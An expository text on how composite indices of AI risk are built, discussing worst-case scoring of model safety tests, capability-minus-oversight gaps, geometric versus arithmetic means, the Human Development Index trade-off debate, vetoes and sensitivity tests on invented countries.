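One weakness is also enough when an attacker can choose among several methods. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that scores 18 AI models on safety. They took 1,188 items from 19 existing tests of weapons knowledge, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They varied each item in several ways that kept the harm the same, and also embedded it in a simulated work task. Users can see either the average over all these conditions or a worst-case score, which averages the model's lowest result on each item.

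Scores fall by 14 to 37 points in the worst-case view. That view is more realistic for deliberate misuse, since someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. For accidents, where nobody is looking for the weak spot, the average is probably more realistic.

### Whether oversight keeps pace

A gap measure subtracts oversight from capability. It suits the question raised by the AGILE Index's guiding principle, which is whether governance matches development. Q has the widest gap, at 0.3, although P has far more capability.

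Subtracting oversight from capability is still an additive rule. If weak oversight is 1 minus oversight, the result equals capability plus weak oversight, minus 1, so it ranks countries exactly as an equally weighted sum of those two factors would. The rule allows full compensation, so a country with capability of 0.9 and oversight of 0.6 gets the same score, 0.3, as one with capability of 0.4 and oversight of 0.1.

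Using the gap also means assuming that each step in capability requires an equal step in oversight. Suppose instead that the oversight a country needs is the square of its capability, so modest systems need little and powerful ones need a lot. P then needs 0.81 and has 0.7, a shortfall of 0.11. Q needs 0.25 and has 0.2, a shortfall of 0.05. R needs 0.04 and has 0.1, more than enough. P now has the widest gap, so the result depends on how much oversight a given level of capability requires.

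When an index averages gaps across countries, one country's surplus oversight cancels out another's shortfall. Gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 average to zero, but the second country's spare regulators don't protect the first country's laboratories. Counting every surplus as zero avoids this and gives an average shortfall of 0.2.

One proposal for a gap index, the Alignment Preparedness Index, would compare a country's computing power with its AI safety laws and track how the two change. Tracking changes removes some of the difficulty with units. If computing power quadruples while a measure of safety law grows by half, their ratio rises by a factor of 2.7, whether the index maker counts chips or calculations per second. The index maker would still have to assume that a doubling of computing power calls for a doubling of law. A count of laws would also not show whether anyone enforces them, and computing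 power is only one of the things needed to build capable AI.

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. R scores 2.00 on capability divided by oversight, well above P, although it has hardly any AI. If its oversight score were 0.05 instead of 0.10, its ratio would be 4.00 and it would rank as the most dangerous of the three. A ratio works best when both quantities are well above zero and have natural units, such as the number of frontier models per government evaluator.

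Emmerson and colleagues combine capability and safety in another way, and let the user decide how much capability counts. Their formula is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score from 0 to 100, c is a measure of capability, and w is the setting of a slider. At w = 0 the score reflects only how safely the model behaves, and at w = 1 it reflects only how weak the model is. They report that the order of the models can change substantially as the slider moves.

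This formula counts high capability as dangerous in itself. Suppose one model scores 95 for both safety and capability, and another scores 30 for safety and 20 for capability. At w = 0.5, the formula gives the first model 21.8 and the second 49.0, so the very capable and very safe model looks worse. If danger were instead capability multiplied by unsafe behaviour, the first model would get 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the second 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the second model would look worse. The product suits someone who trusts the safety tests, while the dashboard's formula suits someone who doubts that any test can show a very capable model to be safe.

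### Units and zeros

Some aggregation rules produce a different ranking when the units of measurement change. Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch identified which ones in *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004). Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example from the Netherlands, where sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons.

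| Phosphorus measured in | Arithmetic mean, 1980 → 1985 | Geometric mean, 1980 → 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Kilotons | 258 → 255 | 253.5 → 249.0 |
| Units of 100 tonnes | 1,635 → 1,650 | 801.6 → 787.4 |

The arithmetic mean shows pollution falling in the first row and rising in the second, although the rows differ only in the unit. The geometric mean shows it falling in both. Multiplying one quantity by ten multiplies every geometric mean by the same number, so their order cannot change.

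Ebert and Welsch's general result depends on whether each quantity has a natural zero, as weight does but temperature in Celsius does not, and on whether the index maker can change the unit of each quantity separately. They look for rules under which the total responds smoothly to every quantity and the trade-off between two quantities doesn't depend on a third.

| Natural zero? | Units can change | Rules that always keep their order |
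|---|---|---|
| Yes | Separately | Geometric mean |
| Yes | Only together | A family of means that includes the arithmetic and the geometric |
| No | Only together | Weighted sum |
| No | Separately | None, except using a single quantity and ignoring the rest |

This is a strong argument for using the geometric mean with quantities that have natural zeros and unrelated units, such as numbers of chips and of regulators. But most AI indices first convert their indicators with min-max scaling. That removes the problem of units but sets the zero at the lowest country in the sample, so a capability score of 0 does not mean that a country has no AI. If a country with even less capability joins the index, the other scores shift, and the geometric mean can then rank the existing countries differently.

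Adding 0.5 to every danger factor of the invented countries changes the products to 1.456 for P, 1.430 for Q and 0.686 for R, which puts P back above Q. P and Q tie when the added constant is 0.3. The larger the constant, the more the product behaves like a sum, because the differences between countries become small compared with the constant. The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI used a constant equivalent to 0.5 here, so its test was milder than true multiplication.

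An index maker who wants to multiply indicators can keep their natural zeros by dividing each one by a fixed reference value, without subtracting the minimum. This works for capability and adoption but not for weak oversight, whose zero would be perfect oversight, a standard nobody has defined. The ratio of capability to oversight avoids this problem because it never reverses the oversight score, but is unstable when oversight is close to zero.

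### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of health, education and income because it no longer wanted to assume that a gain in one could fully make up for a loss in another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula had made some of the index's trade-offs much worse.

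In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, the answer was $0.51 per person per year, less than 0.3% of average income, so a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, the figure was about $9,000. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, while average income was only 460 times as high. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value the index placed on a longer life in all but eight of 169 countries.

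This happens because a geometric mean responds to proportional changes. If a country's income score is 0.01, raising it by another 0.01 doubles it, which is enough to offset the halving of its health score. The UN agency chose this rule to stop countries from neglecting one area, but in countries with very low incomes it lets a small gain in the income score offset a large loss in health.

Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, argued that such trade-offs are not relevant to it. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodriguez had accepted the case for the new formula, which rested on the old one's unreasonable trade-offs. That reply is convincing, because anyone who chooses a formula for its trade-offs cannot reasonably ignore them afterwards. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the new index valued extra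 schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative.

*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion proposed has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends some limit on compensation between dimensions, arguing that balanced development matters for both societies and individuals.

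A danger index that multiplies capability by weak oversight (one minus the oversight score) has the same problem at its safe end. If capability doubles, a country with an oversight score of 0.20 would have to raise it to 0.60 to keep the product unchanged. A country at 0.95 would only have to reach 0.975, a change far too small to measure reliably. A government with a good reputation could therefore offset a large increase in capability with one more regulation. Index makers could guard against this by publishing the trade-offs, such as how much oversight offsets a doubling of capability at several starting points, and asking experts whether they are acceptable.

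### Rules that use only who is ahead

The weights in a weighted sum act as exchange rates, and Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, consider it a basic error to treat them as measures of importance. They imagine an index in which €100 million of national income makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the index maker switches to income per person, the weight on income has to change to keep that trade the same, even though income is as important to the index maker as before.

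Munda and Nardo conclude that an index whose weights are meant to express importance needs a non-compensatory rule, which uses the order of countries on each indicator and ignores the size of the gaps between them. The Copeland rule, for example, compares countries in pairs. Under such a rule, a huge advantage on one indicator cannot make up for small deficits on several others.

P is more dangerous than Q on capability and adoption, and Q is more dangerous than R on the same two, so equal weights give the order P, Q, R. If weak oversight has more than half of the total weight, the order becomes R, Q, P. No weights put Q first, because it is in the middle on every factor. The product ranks Q first because all its factors are fairly high, but non-compensatory ranking uses only the order on each factor and ignores the sizes. This makes it a poor fit for danger, where the size of a lead in capability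 could matter a great deal.

Such rules can also produce cycles. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants whose levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two pollutants rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, so pollution seems to get worse both times. Yet two of the three are lower in the third year than in the first. An AI index that used this rule could show risk rising every year even though, by the same rule, the last year was safer than the first.

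The main advantage of these rules is that they work with poor data. Experts may agree that one country's oversight is better than another's without agreeing on how much better. Weighted sums and products also need the size of the difference.

### Vetoes

A veto lets one failure override everything else. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that answer medical questions, gives points for correct elements of an answer and deducts them for errors, but any answer with a critical error scores zero.

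*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted average cannot enforce a minimum standard on a critical measure. Unless that measure carries all the weight, a system can fail it completely and still outscore one that does better on it. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a company with zero on existential safety and full marks on the other five domains would score 83% overall and beat a company with 80% on all six. The remedy is to set minimum standards first and use the score only to rank systems that meet them.

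If a veto requires a country to reach an oversight score of 0.50 to avoid the worst class, countries at 0.49 and 0.51 get very different results, although the measurement error is probably larger than the difference between them. A veto also removes information, because an answer with one critical error scores the same as an answer with ten. These drawbacks may be acceptable for catastrophic risk if the veto applies to something observers can check, such as whether a regulator has the legal power to stop the deployment of a model. If the veto were based on a vague score, people would mostly argue about how the score was set instead.

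### A profile without a total

The makers of a danger index could also publish the factors side by side without a total. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion calls a composite index a "mashup index" when theory and experience give its makers little guidance, leaving them free to set many of its parts. An index that merges AI capability, adoption and oversight fits this description well.

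*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* covers 24 countries and finds that those with similar overall readiness differ in safety research, independent verification, public participation and ability to coordinate institutions. A total score would hide these differences. For severe risks, the report gives more emphasis to tests before deployment, monitoring for dangerous levels of capability, and international warnings. A country could lack all three and still have an average profile.

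The case for a total is mainly practical. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) report that supporters of composite indices say they summarise complicated issues for decision-makers, are easier to interpret than many separate trends, and attract public interest. If index makers leave out the total, journalists may well compute one, probably with equal weights and without considering which components raise risk and which lower it.

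More detail does not guarantee better understanding either. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, which lets users change the settings and trace each score to its tests. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. These are self-reports, so actual understanding may have been lower.

A partial ranking is a reasonable compromise. The index's makers would call one country more dangerous than another only when it is at least as bad on every factor, and would leave other pairs unranked. P, Q and R would be unranked against each other, because the three scores alone can't settle their order. In a table of a hundred countries, many pairs would probably still have a clear order.

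### Testing a disputed direction

Varying s, the share of adoption's effect that raises danger, shows how much a ranking depends on the assumed direction of that effect. The example below also varies the weights and the aggregation rule, and recomputes the danger scores of P, Q and R for every combination of the three choices.

- **Direction.** Adoption lowers danger (s = 0), does both equally (s = 0.5) or raises it (s = 1).
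- **Weights.** All three factors count equally, capability counts double, or weak oversight counts double.
- **Rule.** The index uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

These make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. The next table compares them with the six in which adoption always raises danger, the only ones a standard robustness test would cover.

| Country | Ranks when adoption always raises danger | Ranks when the direction varies | Versions in first place (of 18) |
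|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1–2 | 1–3 | 6 |
| Q | 1–2 | 1–2 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 1–3 | 3 |

With the direction fixed, R ranks last in every version, and an analyst would report that rank as completely secure. When the direction varies, R can rank anywhere, including first. Q has the most stable position because it is never the safest of the three.

The next table gives the first-order sensitivity index of each choice for each country's rank. The last column gives the remainder, which comes from interactions.

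| Country | Direction | Weights | Rule | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Q | 7% | 22% | 11% | 59% |
| R | 41% | 29% | 1% | 30% |

R's rank depends most on whether using AI is dangerous, so R's government would gain most from evidence on that question. P's rank depends most on how much weight capability and oversight should get. The aggregation rule has little effect on the ranks by itself, partly because with only three countries most ranks stay the same when the formula changes. It has more effect on which country comes first, since Q leads in three of the nine arithmetic versions and six of the nine geometric ones.

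The same step would be easy to add to a full audit. Testing three settings for one disputed direction would increase the number of main versions in the audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI from 42 to 126. If several directions are in dispute, the number of combinations grows quickly, so it is simpler to draw a random value of s for each indicator.

Analysts running such a test should vary only the directions that informed people dispute, because reversing everything would give every country a rank interval from first to last. In a readiness index, for example, the direction of research spending should stay fixed, since the definition of readiness settles it. Analysts should also avoid combinations of choices that nobody believes, which could arise if they draw each choice independently. Someone who thinks adoption is dangerous, for instance, may also think that oversight matters more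 than capability. Asking a range of experts for complete sets of choices, and drawing from those, would solve this.

For comparisons over time, Welsch suggests that when every rule depends on arbitrary choices, analysts should compute many versions and report how many show an improvement. Suppose Q's adoption rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and its oversight improves from 0.20 to 0.25. Its danger score rises in 6 of the 18 versions, all of them ones where adoption only raises danger, and falls in the other 12. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, the score rises only if s is above 0.625, so Q's new regulations were enough to offset the extra use of AI unless well over half of the effect of adoption is harmful.
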